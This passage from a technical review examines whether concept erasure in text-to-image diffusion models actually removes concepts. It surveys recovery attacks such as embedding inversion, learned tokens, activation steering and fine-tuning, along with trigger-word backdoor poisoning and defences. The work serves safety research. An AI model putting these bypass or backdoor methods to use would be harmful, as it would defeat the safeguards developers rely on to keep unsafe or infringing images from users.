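The paper measures safety regardless of input by considering prompts up to a fixed maximum length. The edit met this standard on toy models, but the paper calls the same evaluation impractical for large models, so the developer needs another way to choose the edit strength α. The developer uses a procedure called Diverse Inversion to search for a large and varied set of token embeddings that all evoke the concept, then uses them to choose an α that balances safety against the model's other abilities. The edit itself doesn't depend on the input, but its strength in a large model still depends on which embeddings the search finds.

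Lu and colleagues found that learned tokens recovered the concept from task-vector models in 6.2% of cases, UnlearnDiffAtk in 10.3% and the noise probe in 11.0%. These are good results for a method that was not trained against those attacks, but each attack still sometimes succeeded, so the method fell short of its goal.

### What a guarantee would need

To guarantee safety against every embedding, a developer would have to prove that h(z) stays below some small number for all z. None of the methods discussed here does this for a full-size image model. ESD and UCE lower h at chosen embeddings. RACE lowers it near one embedding, at the points its search finds. STEREO and SuMa lower it at several learned tokens and anything similar. Farashah and colleagues proved a bound for TEA, but it applies to an average over prompts and assumes that the prompts pass through the edited encoder.

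The learned-token tests don't cover the whole embedding space either. Nguyen and colleagues measured STEREO's 0% for Van Gogh's style with a single free token, and an attacker who adjusts all 59,136 numbers in z might do better.

A proof could start from the fact that small changes to an embedding produce small changes in the picture. Let h′ be the edited denoiser's version of h, and suppose a developer could show that h′ rises by at most 0.01 when no number in z changes by more than r. If a test then found h′ = 0.01 at one embedding, h′ would be at most 0.02 throughout the box of half-width r around it. But even a box twice as wide contains 2^59,136 such boxes, a number with about 17,800 digits, which is far too many to test one at a time. A proof for all z would have to use the structure of the denoiser, or show that the denoiser cannot produce the concept under any conditioning.

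## Whether a recovered image shows that the denoiser still holds the concept

A picture of the erased concept alone doesn't show that the model still contains that concept, because some of the picture may have come from what the attacker supplied. A photocopier, for example, can reproduce a Van Gogh without storing his style. Most attacks on erased models end with such a picture, and the papers that describe them usually conclude that the model still contains the concept.

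Encoder-side erasure doesn't raise this problem, because it leaves the denoiser as it was. For denoiser-side erasure, a recovered picture has three possible readings:

- **Retained knowledge.** The edited denoiser still contains what the original learned about the concept, and the attack found a way to use it.
- **General reconstruction.** The denoiser can rebuild many kinds of picture, including kinds that were not in its training data, because it learned how edges, surfaces and shading usually fit together.
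- **Information carried in.** The attacker's input already describes the concept, or even one particular picture of it, and the denoiser only has to pass this on.

These can all be true of the same picture. How much information the attacker can supply depends partly on the size of the input. The table gives the input sizes for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Input | Numbers in it | Can the attacker reuse it for new pictures? |
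|---|---|---|
| A learned token embedding | 768 | Yes, with new prompts and new seeds |
| An initial latent | 16,384 | No, under a fixed condition it leads to one picture |
| A conditioning embedding | 59,136 | Yes, with new seeds |

An initial latent has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, so it has room for the whole compressed picture. A token embedding is much smaller and has to work with every seed, so it can't specify the position of each brushstroke. A conditioning embedding is larger than the compressed picture, so optimising one against a single picture is likely to raise the same difficulty as optimising an initial latent.

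### Running the sampler backwards

Several studies recover erased concepts by inversion, which starts from a finished picture and calculates an initial latent that leads to it. They use a sampler, DDIM, that adds no new randomness after the start. Write aₜ for the share of the image that remains at noise level t, so that xₜ = √aₜ·x₀ + √(1−aₜ)·ε, and D for the denoiser's noise prediction at xₜ. One step estimates the finished latent and then moves to a slightly lower noise level:

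x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1−aₜ)·D) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁·x̂₀ + √(1−aₜ₋₁)·D

Inversion solves the second equation for xₜ, given xₜ₋₁. This is difficult because D also depends on xₜ, and inversion methods differ mainly in how precisely they handle that dependence.

With many small steps, the sampler approximates a differential equation. If the denoiser is smooth, that equation has a backward solution from any picture, so every picture has an initial latent that leads to it, whatever the denoiser has learned.

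An extreme example makes this concrete. Suppose a denoiser has learned only that the numbers in a finished latent have mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing at all about objects. Its best prediction of the noise is then √(1−aₜ)·xₜ. Substituting this for D gives

xₜ₋₁ = [√(aₜ₋₁aₜ) + √((1−aₜ₋₁)(1−aₜ))]·xₜ

For small steps the factor in brackets is just below 1, so the sampler returns the latent almost unchanged. An attacker who wants an image of a tench can supply the latent of a tench photograph, scaled up very slightly to offset this factor, and the decoder will turn it back into the photograph. The attack success rate would be close to 100% even though the denoiser has learned nothing about fish.

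A successful inversion is therefore weak evidence that the denoiser still holds the concept. To strengthen that evidence, a study has to show either that random sampling could easily have produced the latent, or that the same procedure fails for things the model never learned.

### Recovery without a prompt

Xiang and colleagues published TINA, a text-free inversion attack, in March 2026. The attacker has the erased model's weights and a picture of the concept. In their tests, the picture came from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. TINA inverts the picture to a latent, and the erased model then generates an image from that latent, both under the null prompt. Guidance has no effect because the predictions with and without a prompt are identical.

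The usual shortcut for inversion makes a small error at each step, and without a prompt the errors add up. TINA corrects each step by optimisation, and its success depends heavily on how precise the correction is. On an ESD model with tench erased, ordinary inversion guided by the prompt succeeded in 30% of attempts, TINA with too little optimisation in 46%, and full TINA in 70%.

The table gives TINA's success rates for some of the models that Xiang and colleagues attacked.

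| Erased model | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 78.87% | 70% | Not tested |
| ESD | 82.39% | 70% | 70% |
| MACE | 92.96% | 72% | Not tested |
| SalUn | 71.13% | Not tested | 72% |
| STEREO | 80.99% | 44% | 72% |

The other attacks on objects and styles had rarely succeeded against STEREO. The best of them recovered tench in 2% of attempts and Van Gogh's style in 4%.

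Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods hide visual knowledge without removing it. This is certainly right for AdvUnlearn, since its denoiser is the original one. The AdvUnlearn row is therefore also a baseline for what TINA achieves on an unedited denoiser, though a rough one because AdvUnlearn's encoder may change the null condition. Most of the edited denoisers score about as high or higher. We would see this if none of the edits removed the concept, but also if TINA didn't need the denoiser to hold the concept, as with the denoiser that has learned nothing about fish.

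STEREO's 44% for Van Gogh's style is the exception. The failed recoveries kept the target's layout but lost its brushwork and strong colours. If the latent carried all the information in the picture, the edit could not have made this difference. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's training disturbed the denoiser's internal representation of the style. However, STEREO also damages unrelated concepts, so the edited model may just be worse at reconstructing detailed pictures. Imprecise inversion produces similar failures on other models, keeping the composition but blurring the brushstrokes. Inverting other painters' works through the same model would help to separate these explanations.

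Xiang and colleagues also projected the latents onto two dimensions, using 50 for each of four erased objects. The latents did not group by object, but the activations they produced in the middle of the denoiser did. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the latents are like random noise and that the denoiser supplies the concept. But two photographs of churches can have quite different layouts, so latents that each contained a whole church might not group either. And the activations might group by object in any network that is reconstructing churches and fish.

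Weng and colleagues had already run a similar test on ten everyday categories in M-ErasureBench. With latents inverted on the erased model and the null prompt, the category reappeared in 92.9% of pictures for ESD, 94.9% for UCE and 94.4% for Receler. These rates are more than three times those with a prompt that names the category. Even when the attacker combined an inverted latent with the erased name, which these models have learned to resist, the rate stayed above 50%.

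When pictures were inverted on the original model and their latents passed to the erased models, the rates under the null prompt were 57.3% for ESD, 95.2% for UCE and 79.0% for Receler. UCE's rate hardly changed, probably because its edit targets the vectors of particular words, and a null prompt contains none of those words.

Weng and colleagues justify the test on the ground that an inverted latent inherently preserves information about the concept, which is the third reading.

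Their proposed defence, IRECE, gives some evidence for that reading. It uses the denoiser's attention maps to find the part of the latent where the object is forming, replaces that part with fresh noise about a fifth of the way through denoising, and lets the erased model continue. Under the null prompt, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Aeroplanes and ships mostly vanished, while cats and dogs turned into something else, and the surroundings stayed much the same. So the erased models often did not draw the object again, even in a scene built around it. But an unedited model might sometimes leave the object out too, since a null prompt doesn't mention it.

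### How ordinary the latents are

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether the latents found by inversion could plausibly come up by chance. They reasoned that a model with churches erased should have no likely initial latent that leads to a good picture of a church. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench), though not every combination. Unlike TINA, they kept each picture's caption as the prompt during inversion.

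They measured likelihood with the negative log-likelihood of the latent under the normal distribution from which initial latents normally come:

NLL(x_T) = (k/2)·log 2π + ½‖x_T‖², with k = 16,384

Random latents have an NLL of about 23,250, give or take about 90. For each model, Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted pictures of the erased concept and ordinary photographs from COCO. They then used the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one set of values has to shift to match another, to compare each group's NLLs with those of random latents. Their score is

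d = (distance for the erased concept) / (distance for the ordinary photographs)

A large d would mean that erasure had pushed the concept towards unlikely latents. The table shows d for the unedited model and four of the erased models.

| Model | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Tench | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.17 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| ESD | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.43 | 0.42 | 1.77 |
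| Forget-Me-Not | 1.96 | 1.83 | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.18 |
| SPM | 2.01 | 1.94 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.02 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

Erasure barely changes the scores for objects, and it mostly lowers the score for Van Gogh's style, when it should raise it. Picture quality barely changes either. Every model reconstructed churches about equally accurately, and a classifier recognised a church in 96% of the results, with or without erasure. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the latents for erased concepts are about as likely as those for ordinary pictures, and that the methods did not truly erase anything.

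They treat values below 1 as a sign that a model erased a concept only through its name. But the unedited model already scores 0.52 for tench because photographs of tench differ from COCO photographs, so it is more useful to compare an edited model's score with the unedited model's than with 1.

A more important limitation of the formula is that, apart from a constant, the NLL depends only on ‖x_T‖, the length of the latent. Rusanovsky and colleagues point out that a latent of all zeros therefore has the best possible likelihood but still gives a poor picture, which is why they compare distributions instead of preferring low values. The measure can detect latents that are too long or too short, but any latent of about the right length, 128, will look ordinary, even one that contains a scaled copy of a church.

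Another of their experiments suggests that the latents contain something about the picture. They took a picture of an erased concept and searched for several latents that lead to it, starting each search from an unrelated COCO photograph. They found at least ten for every picture they tried. On ESD models, the average cosine distance between these latents was 0.58 for a Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for a tench. Rusanovsky and colleagues emphasise how far apart the latents are, which implies that a developer couldn't remove a picture by blocking one latent. But these distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.42 and 0.31, while two random latents of this size nearly always have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so latents that lead to the same picture have a lot in common. Some of this similarity may be a pattern that inversion leaves in all its results, but some of it probably comes from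 the picture.

Their definition of memory deliberately counts a model as remembering a concept if it can generate it, whether this comes from its training pictures or from its ability to generalise. Their results fit this definition well, but they don't show whether the model retained the concept or reconstructed it from general ability.

### Testing things the model never learned

Rusanovsky and colleagues included one control. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model from which churches had been erased. The model would not have learned this jumble as a concept in training, but it still reconstructed the image to some extent. After they put the reconstruction's patches back in order, its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original photograph's, although a classifier's confidence that it showed a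 church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

However, the shuffled picture was reconstructed much less accurately than the intact photograph of the church. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 15 dB, against 26.3 dB for the intact photograph. A drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error, so the shuffled picture's squared error was about thirteen times as large. Its latent was also less likely, with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 23,890 against 23,050, and was about 4% too long, while the intact photograph's latent was about 1% too short.

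Inversion therefore cannot recover every image, and the denoiser's training clearly affects the result. But shuffling removes much more than the church, and it adds sharp edges between patches that no photograph has. The control, which uses a single picture, shows that the denoiser reconstructs natural-looking pictures better than scrambled ones. Any model trained on photographs should do that, so the control is weak evidence about churches.

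*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* has a better-designed control for learned tokens. Pham and colleagues recognized that if textual inversion could produce new concepts, its success against erased models would not show that those models still held the concept. They first compared film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A search of LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned web images, found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spiderman 2099, who appears in a film released after the dataset was compiled. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

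They then trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, leaving all the zeros out of one model's training data. Textual inversion for zero worked worse on that model, even though a zero is easy to assemble from parts of other digits.

These results favour retained knowledge as an explanation for recovered concepts, at least for learned tokens. But Pham and colleagues show sample pictures and give no success rates for either test, so we don't know how large the gap was. A model of handwritten digits also has far less general ability than Stable Diffusion, whose training images are so varied that it can probably approximate objects that aren't in them. For example, it might approximate somebody's own toy by combining plush fabric, button eyes and features of other toys from its training data.

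A decisive control would apply the design of the digit experiment to a full text-to-image model. Researchers would train one model on all the data and another on the same data without, say, tench, then erase tench from the first. They would run the same attack on all three. Write r₀ for the recovery rate on the unedited model, r′ for the erased one and r₋ for the one that never saw a tench. The share of the concept's effect that survived erasure would then be roughly

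(r′ − r₋) / (r₀ − r₋)

Suppose attempts to recover a tench succeed 80% of the time on the original model (r₀) and 70% of the time on the erased model (r′). If they also succeed 65% of the time on a model that never saw a tench, only a third of the effect of having learned the concept has survived erasure. If they succeed 5% of the time on that model, 87% of the effect has survived. The erased model's recovery rate is 70% in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much of the effect remains.

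Training two large models for this purpose takes a lot of compute, but some approximations need less. Xiang and colleagues nearly ran one. When they set out to repeat their attack, TINA, on PixArt, whose denoiser is a transformer, they found that the model could not draw a tench (a kind of fish) even before erasure, so they switched to parachutes. Running TINA for tench anyway would have shown whether the attack can recover an image of something the model cannot draw when prompted. If it had failed, their other results would be much more convincing.

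### Directions taken from the original model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested erased models by changing the denoiser's internal activations. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model.

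They gave both models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and looked for features that responded to the concept in the original model but much less in the erased one. They combined the ten best features at each of three places in the denoiser into a direction, using the strengths measured in the original model. They added this direction to the erased model's activations while it processed prompts for the concept. The direction stayed the same for every prompt and seed, and the test scenes were not among those used to find it. As a control, they gave the same strengths to randomly chosen features.

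The tests covered six denoiser-side methods and thirteen concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the average share of images in which a detector found the concept, for one of the two ways of choosing the places.

| Kind of concept | Unedited model | Erased model with the direction | Erased model with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100% | 68% | 4% |
| Nudity | 91% | 66% | 5% |
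| Art styles | 71% | 24% | 1% |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 94% | 17% | 1% |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the direction beat the random features by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Taking the better result from their two ways of choosing the places, they recovered the concept in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept for objects and nudity, and in 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material. All five successes for styles were for Seurat's style.

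The near-zero controls show that a strong disturbance is not enough by itself to bring the concept back. A direction built for a different concept also did little, averaging 4%. But the cat direction comes from a model that can draw cats, so these controls don't exclude the possibility that it adds information about cats to the erased model. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding an early version of the cat direction while an erased model processed prompts for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with random features. The direction evidently carries much of the instruction to draw a cat.

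The cat direction can't describe a whole cat, though. It consists of 30 feature strengths that the software adds equally at every position in the picture, so it contains no outline, and the denoiser has to supply the shape. Five of the six methods edit only cross-attention and leave the other layers unchanged. Those layers learned to respond to the original model's internal signals for cats and will still do so. The sixth method, ESD-u, edits the other layers instead, and recovery from it was weaker. The cat direction worked in 10% of its pictures, compared with 74% for ESD-x. There are exceptions, such as bicycles, which came back every time from both, but overall the pattern fits retained knowledge better than general reconstruction.

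The table's low rates for styles and characters show that the sparse direction rarely worked on them. They don't show more thorough erasure, because other attacks were more successful. Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler direction, the average difference between activations with and without the concept. It restored Van Gogh's style after UCE in 65% of pictures, compared with 15% for the sparse direction, and Monet's after ESD-u in 88%, compared with none. These pictures had the brushwork but usually not the composition. A learned token restored Van Gogh's style after ESD-x every time.

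Shi and colleagues list several possible explanations for their results: the edit may have weakened the concept's signals, the direction may bypass the edited part, or the model may build the concept out of the supplied information. They leave unresolved how much information remains after erasure. They call their main results exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling parts of the method. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new scenes for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, far below the 76% in their main results for the same case. It found none with random features. People who judged a sample of cat pictures accepted 10 of 20 as showing a cat in the requested scene, against 1 of 20 for the random control. Detectors sometimes respond to fragments, and some of the failed pictures contained cat fur but no cat. In a small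 trial on FLUX.1-schnell, the direction restored English springer spaniels in 11 of 48 pictures and random features did so in 8, which is no clear difference.

### Stopping the image and removing the concept

A defender who only wants to prevent pictures of a church doesn't need to know whether the church in a recovered image came from the weights or from the attacker, because the picture is equally unwelcome either way. This defender cares about what attackers end up with that they didn't already have.

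On that measure, TINA is a weak attack, because it starts with a picture of the concept and ends with a close copy of it. Shi and colleagues class it as an "oracle" because it receives the exact picture it is supposed to recover. An inverted latent is more useful if the attacker then edits the picture with a new prompt, a practice that led Weng and colleagues to test inverted latents. SAE-Audit produces new scenes, but it needs the original model, and anyone who has that model can already use it to generate the concept. Learned tokens should worry this defender most, because they need only the erased model and a few example pictures, and they produce the concept in scenes that weren't in those pictures.

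The readings matter to a publisher who tells a painter that a model no longer contains their style, because that statement is false only if the model has retained knowledge of the style. A 70% success rate for TINA doesn't refute the statement unless the same attack does clearly worse on a model that never learned the style. Even a rate of zero wouldn't confirm it, because another attack may succeed, as the simpler direction did for Monet.

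The weights can sometimes show whether the denoiser still holds the concept, without an attack. Erasure in the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the claim that the released model no longer holds the concept is false. If the edit was confined to cross-attention, most of the denoiser is still unchanged, and a publisher making that claim would have to show that the concept was stored in the part that changed.

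## Which attackers robust erasure can stop

The bypass argument counts against a defence only if the defence is meant to stop people who supply embeddings. Robust encoders, such as those of Zhang and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues, are mostly designed to stop people who write adversarial prompts, and they work well against these attackers. Whether that is enough for a publisher depends on who can access the model and which inputs they can use.

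### People who can only type

Many unwanted pictures come from people who didn't ask for them. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of real users' prompts in which many that led to unsafe pictures looked harmless. These users aren't searching for the worst input, so the average risk over typical prompts is a good measure of their risk, and both kinds of erasure lower that average a great deal. Denoiser-side erasure probably works better when a scene suggests an object that the prompt doesn't name, such as cars on a motorway.

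An attacker who types adversarial prompts into a hosted service has to go through the company's text encoder. If the company keeps the erased model's weights private, the attacker has to reuse prompts made for other models, which worked about 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn's nudity-erasing encoder. If anyone can download the model, the attacker can tune prompts on their own copy and paste them into the service, which raises the rate to about 20%.

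The company can also filter prompts and finished pictures. Li and colleagues accept that filters are effective, but they object that filters use extra computing time and memory, that they leave the model itself unchanged, and that anyone can remove them from an open model. Only the extra time and memory matter much to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

Filters and erasure fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. A filter that recognises a garbage truck withholds the whole picture, while AdvUnlearn usually returned the parking lot without the truck. A filter on finished pictures is unaffected by how the attacker worded the request, but a filter on prompts has to handle the same strange wordings as the text encoder.

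Suppose an adversarial prompt produces a picture of a garbage truck in 8% of attempts, as UnlearnDiffAtk did against AdvUnlearn, and a picture filter misses 5% of the trucks. If the two failures are independent, 0.4% of attempts succeed. An attacker who tries a hundred times has about a one in three chance of getting a truck past the filter, but by then the company will have seen around eight blocked pictures from the same account. The failures may not be independent, though, since adversarial prompts often produce odd pictures that a filter is more likely to miss.

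### Services that accept more than text

Some services let users upload a picture as a prompt. An image-prompt adapter, a small add-on network, converts the picture into vectors for the denoiser. These vectors bypass the text encoder, so encoder-side erasure has no effect on them. A user can upload a photograph of a garbage truck, and the unedited denoiser will draw one.

Denoiser-side erasure may not help much more here, depending on which layers it changes. IP-Adapter, a well-known design from 2023, gives the uploaded picture its own key and value matrices, separate from those for text. UCE edits only the text matrices, so it leaves this route open too. Methods such as ESD-u edit the denoiser's other layers, which are still used with an image prompt, but only a test could show how often this stops the object from appearing. A simpler option is for the host to run its picture filter on the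 upload as well as the result.

A user of a hosted service could learn a token on the public standard model and upload it. In transfer tests by Weng and colleagues, such tokens brought back everyday objects in 12% to 74% of pictures, depending on the erasure method and the example pictures.

All of those methods edit the denoiser. A host that has edited only the text encoder can perhaps accept learned tokens, because they still pass through the edited encoder. But it shouldn't accept complete conditioning embeddings, which go straight to the unedited denoiser, unless it also filters the generated images.

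Li and colleagues also mention that services that fine-tune a model on a customer's own pictures are spreading rapidly. Their customers change the weights without ever having a copy of them. The host can inspect the training pictures, but the experiments below show that an erased concept can return even when none of those pictures contains it. A filter on finished pictures covers this case too, because it checks the model's output regardless of how the concept returned.

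### Holding the weights without changing them

Pham and colleagues give their attacker the erased model's weights but rule out changing them. This restriction fits poorly with someone who runs the model on their own computer and has no reason to follow it. To learn a token, the attacker already has to calculate gradients through the denoiser, and the same hardware can usually change at least some of the weights.

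Some people do fit Pham and colleagues' description of the attacker, however. A company may run an erased model that is also available for download. Its users can study the downloaded copy for as long as they like, but they can't alter the company's copy, only send it inputs. They fit the description if the service accepts learned tokens. So do users of an application that checks its model file for changes but lets them add tokens.

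Developers of erasure methods often publish the erased weights, which gives attackers white-box access. Weng and colleagues' view that such access is rarely realistic is true for companies that keep their weights private, but not for these published models.

Keeping the weights fixed is still a good rule for a test. If a token of 768 numbers makes the released model draw garbage trucks in many scenes, the publisher can't claim that the attacker taught it about trucks by retraining it. A model that fails this test also fails against attackers who can change the weights, since they can use the same token without changing anything. But passing doesn't show that the model would resist those attackers, because a few minutes of training may restore the erased concept.

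### What it costs to change the weights

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, restored ten kinds of object in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE had removed them. In one attack they used DreamBooth, a standard personalisation method that trains the denoiser on a few pictures of the object. In the other they turned ESD's objective round. To restore churches, they trained the denoiser towards

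D(xₜ, t, z_building) + γ[D(xₜ, t, z_church) − D(xₜ, t, ∅)]

ESD subtracts the bracketed term to move the model away from the concept, and this attack adds it. On ESD models, the reversed objective raised the average share of recognisable pictures from 0.48% to 76.68%, slightly above the unedited model's 74.88%. DreamBooth raised it to 46.98%. When Liu and Zhang timed both attacks on one object, each took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

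The 76.68% probably overstates what an attacker can do with the erased model alone. The attack's formula makes sense if the predictions come from the unedited model, although Liu and Zhang describe the attack as using signals inside the erased model. ESD has trained the erased model so that its term in brackets points away from churches, so adding more of that term should make churches even rarer. The results also fit this reading, since most of the restored objects came back at close to their original rates (89.75% against 89.25% for English springers, for example). An attacker who has the unedited model doesn't need to restore anything. For an attacker who doesn't have it, DreamBooth's 46.98% is the more relevant figure, because DreamBooth requires only example pictures.

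On UCE models, which started at 11.24%, DreamBooth reached 58.25% and the reversed objective reached 48.80%. DreamBooth was also erratic, raising chain saws from 0% to 98.5% but lowering golf balls, which UCE had hardly suppressed, from 68.5% to 15%. The results for art styles, which Liu and Zhang scored by CLIP similarity, are hard to interpret. Caravaggio scored 0.971 after DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model, and that gap is too large to mean only that the pictures look like Caravaggio's work.

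An attacker doesn't need pictures of an erased concept to restore it. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reported that further training could accidentally bring back an erased concept, and George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested this across many erasure methods in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. After erasing golf balls, they fine-tuned the models on ten other things, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated the training pictures with a newer model and used a classifier to discard any that contained a golf ball. Their supplement reports that golf balls then reappeared in 54% of the ESD-u model's pictures, up from none.

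This didn't happen with every method, although the abstract of *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes unlearned concepts reviving in general, and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises the result as a consistent revival across all the methods examined. Golf balls returned in only 11% of pictures for UCE and 4% for Receler, the method that trains against adversarial prompts. For Van Gogh's style, Receler's rate rose from 0% to 13%, while ESD-u's rose from 8% to 44% and SalUn's from 15% to 70%. UCE's low rate for golf balls is also weak evidence that it resists deliberate attacks, since DreamBooth and learned tokens both restore objects in UCE models more than half the time.

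*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains why harmless training can undo an erasure. Before erasure, the weights sit near a minimum of the ordinary training loss. Erasure pushes them away from it, while the term that preserves other abilities keeps them close by. In most methods the push has no natural stopping point, so the weights end up on a slope rather than in a new minimum. Ordinary training then moves them downhill toward the nearest minimum, which is the old one.

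Yuan and colleagues tested this on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained to generate pictures of 20 kinds of object in 50 art styles. They erased Van Gogh's style and then fine-tuned the model on pictures in the other styles. When erasure with ESD, CA or EDiff had run for 1,000 or 2,000 steps, about 400 steps of fine-tuning were enough to bring Van Gogh's style back in at least 98% of pictures. However, the fine-tuning used roughly 19,600 pictures, all generated by the model before erasure. Yuan and colleagues assume that an attacker could generate equally good ones with the erased model. They also count a picture as a Van Gogh if the style is among the classifier's top three predictions.

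The table shows some of these results. The classifiers differ, so it is safe to compare figures only within one study.

| Study | Concept | Erasure method | What the attacker trains on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang | Ten objects | ESD | Pictures of the object | 0.48% | 46.98% |
| Liu and Zhang | Ten objects | UCE | Pictures of the object | 11.24% | 58.25% |
| George and colleagues | Golf ball | ESD-u | Ten other concepts | 0% | 54% |
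| George and colleagues | Golf ball | UCE | Ten other concepts | 1% | 11% |
| George and colleagues | Golf ball | Receler | Ten other concepts | 0% | 4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | ESD, 2,000 steps | Other styles | 0% | 98% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | SalUn, 2,000 steps | Other styles | 0% | 39% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Van Gogh's style | DiMUM, 2,000 steps | Other styles | 0% | 2% |

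### Models built to resist fine-tuning

DiMUM, in the last row, is the defence Yuan and colleagues propose. It trains the model in the ordinary way on prompts that ask for Van Gogh, paired with pictures in another style, rather than pushing the model away from Van Gogh. This loss does have a minimum where the weights can settle, so harmless training is less likely to move them.

Part of DiMUM's advantage is that it needs fewer erasure steps. When erasure ran for 5,000 steps, SalUn's rate after the attack also fell, to 9%, compared with 1% for DiMUM and 91% for ESD. Yuan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning on pictures in Van Gogh's style, which is what someone trying to restore the style would do. The explanation gives no reason to expect DiMUM to withstand this, because such pictures would create a slope leading out of the new minimum.

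Li and colleagues take a different approach in ResAlign, which rehearses the attack during erasure. Write θ for the weights, U(θ) for how well the model predicts pictures of the unwanted content, R(θ) for how far its other predictions have drifted, and θ_FT for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. ResAlign minimises

U(θ) + αR(θ) + β[U(θ_FT) − U(θ)]

The term in brackets is what the model would regain through fine-tuning. Calculating its gradient takes a lot of computation because θ_FT is the result of many training steps. Li and colleagues therefore treat θ_FT as the point that balances the fine-tuning loss against the distance from θ, which lets them approximate the gradient from the end point alone.

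They tested the method mainly on nudity, using prompts from real users. The table gives the share of images that a detector flagged before and after harmless fine-tuning on two public image datasets. The unedited model's share is 36.0%.

| Method | Network it changes | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
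| ResAlign | Denoiser | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The AdvUnlearn row shows that harmless fine-tuning can undo encoder-side erasure as well. After training on DiffusionDB, its model was most of the way back to the unedited one, and worse than ESD's. The fine-tuning may have changed the encoder itself, or the denoiser may have learned to respond to the edited encoder's embeddings, since it would have seen captions encoded that way during training. In the second case, even an encoder unchanged since its release would no longer stop prompts from producing the concept.

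Most of ResAlign's resistance comes from varying the fine-tuning it simulates during training. Without the term in brackets, the share of pictures flagged after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Adding the term with a fixed simulation lowered the share only to 18.3%, varying the simulated data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training method as well brought it to 1.9%. The resistance also extended to two personalisation methods that the simulations did not include, with at most 0.5% of pictures flagged.

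Deliberate recovery is harder to resist. When Li and colleagues mixed unsafe pictures into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign's rate rose too, though it stayed well below those of the other methods. They write that perfect resistance is "inherently difficult-if not impossible", because an attacker can teach the model the erased content as if it were new, and these models learn new things well from a few examples.

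Other attempts support that caution. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) had already found that models built to withstand adversarial prompts could relearn erased concepts. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to slow relearning as much as possible under plain gradient descent. On Stable Diffusion, however, attackers who used Adam, a standard training algorithm, recovered the concept about as easily as from other erased models, so slowing one algorithm achieves little if the attacker can choose another.

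### Poisoning before erasure

All the attackers so far act after the concept has been erased. In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe one who acts before. The attacker takes an open model, trains it to respond to a secret word (the trigger) as it would to a chosen concept, and publishes the result. A company adopts the model, erases the concept from it and offers it to the public. Anyone who knows the trigger can then type it to get the concept back.

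In the most persistent version of the attack, which Grebe and colleagues call ToxE_DISA, the attacker trains the whole denoiser to make

‖D₀(xₜ, t, z_c) − D(xₜ, t, z_trigger)‖²

small, where D₀ is the clean denoiser. Other terms hold its predictions for unrelated prompts and the null prompt in place, so the model seems normal. Erasure then works on the concept's name and on whatever else its search finds, and has no particular reason to find a random string of letters.

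Grebe and colleagues erased celebrities with five methods that change the denoiser, including ESD, UCE and Receler. The trigger still produced the erased person in 57% of pictures on average, and in 82.5% in the worst case. They also tested poison placed only in the text encoder or only in cross-attention, and found it less persistent against several methods. This makes sense for poison in the encoder, because the trigger then produces nearly the same embedding as the person's name, and the erasure was trained on that embedding.

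The tested methods did not include encoder-side erasure. A company could remove poison from the encoder by replacing the encoder with a clean copy, the same swap used to bypass erasure, but this would leave any poison in the denoiser. AdvUnlearn's search for adversarial prompts might find the trigger, but only by chance.

This attacker undermines encoder-side erasure even where it is otherwise safest, in a hosted service that accepts only text. The operator can defend against the attack by starting from weights with a known origin and filtering the generated images in case that fails.

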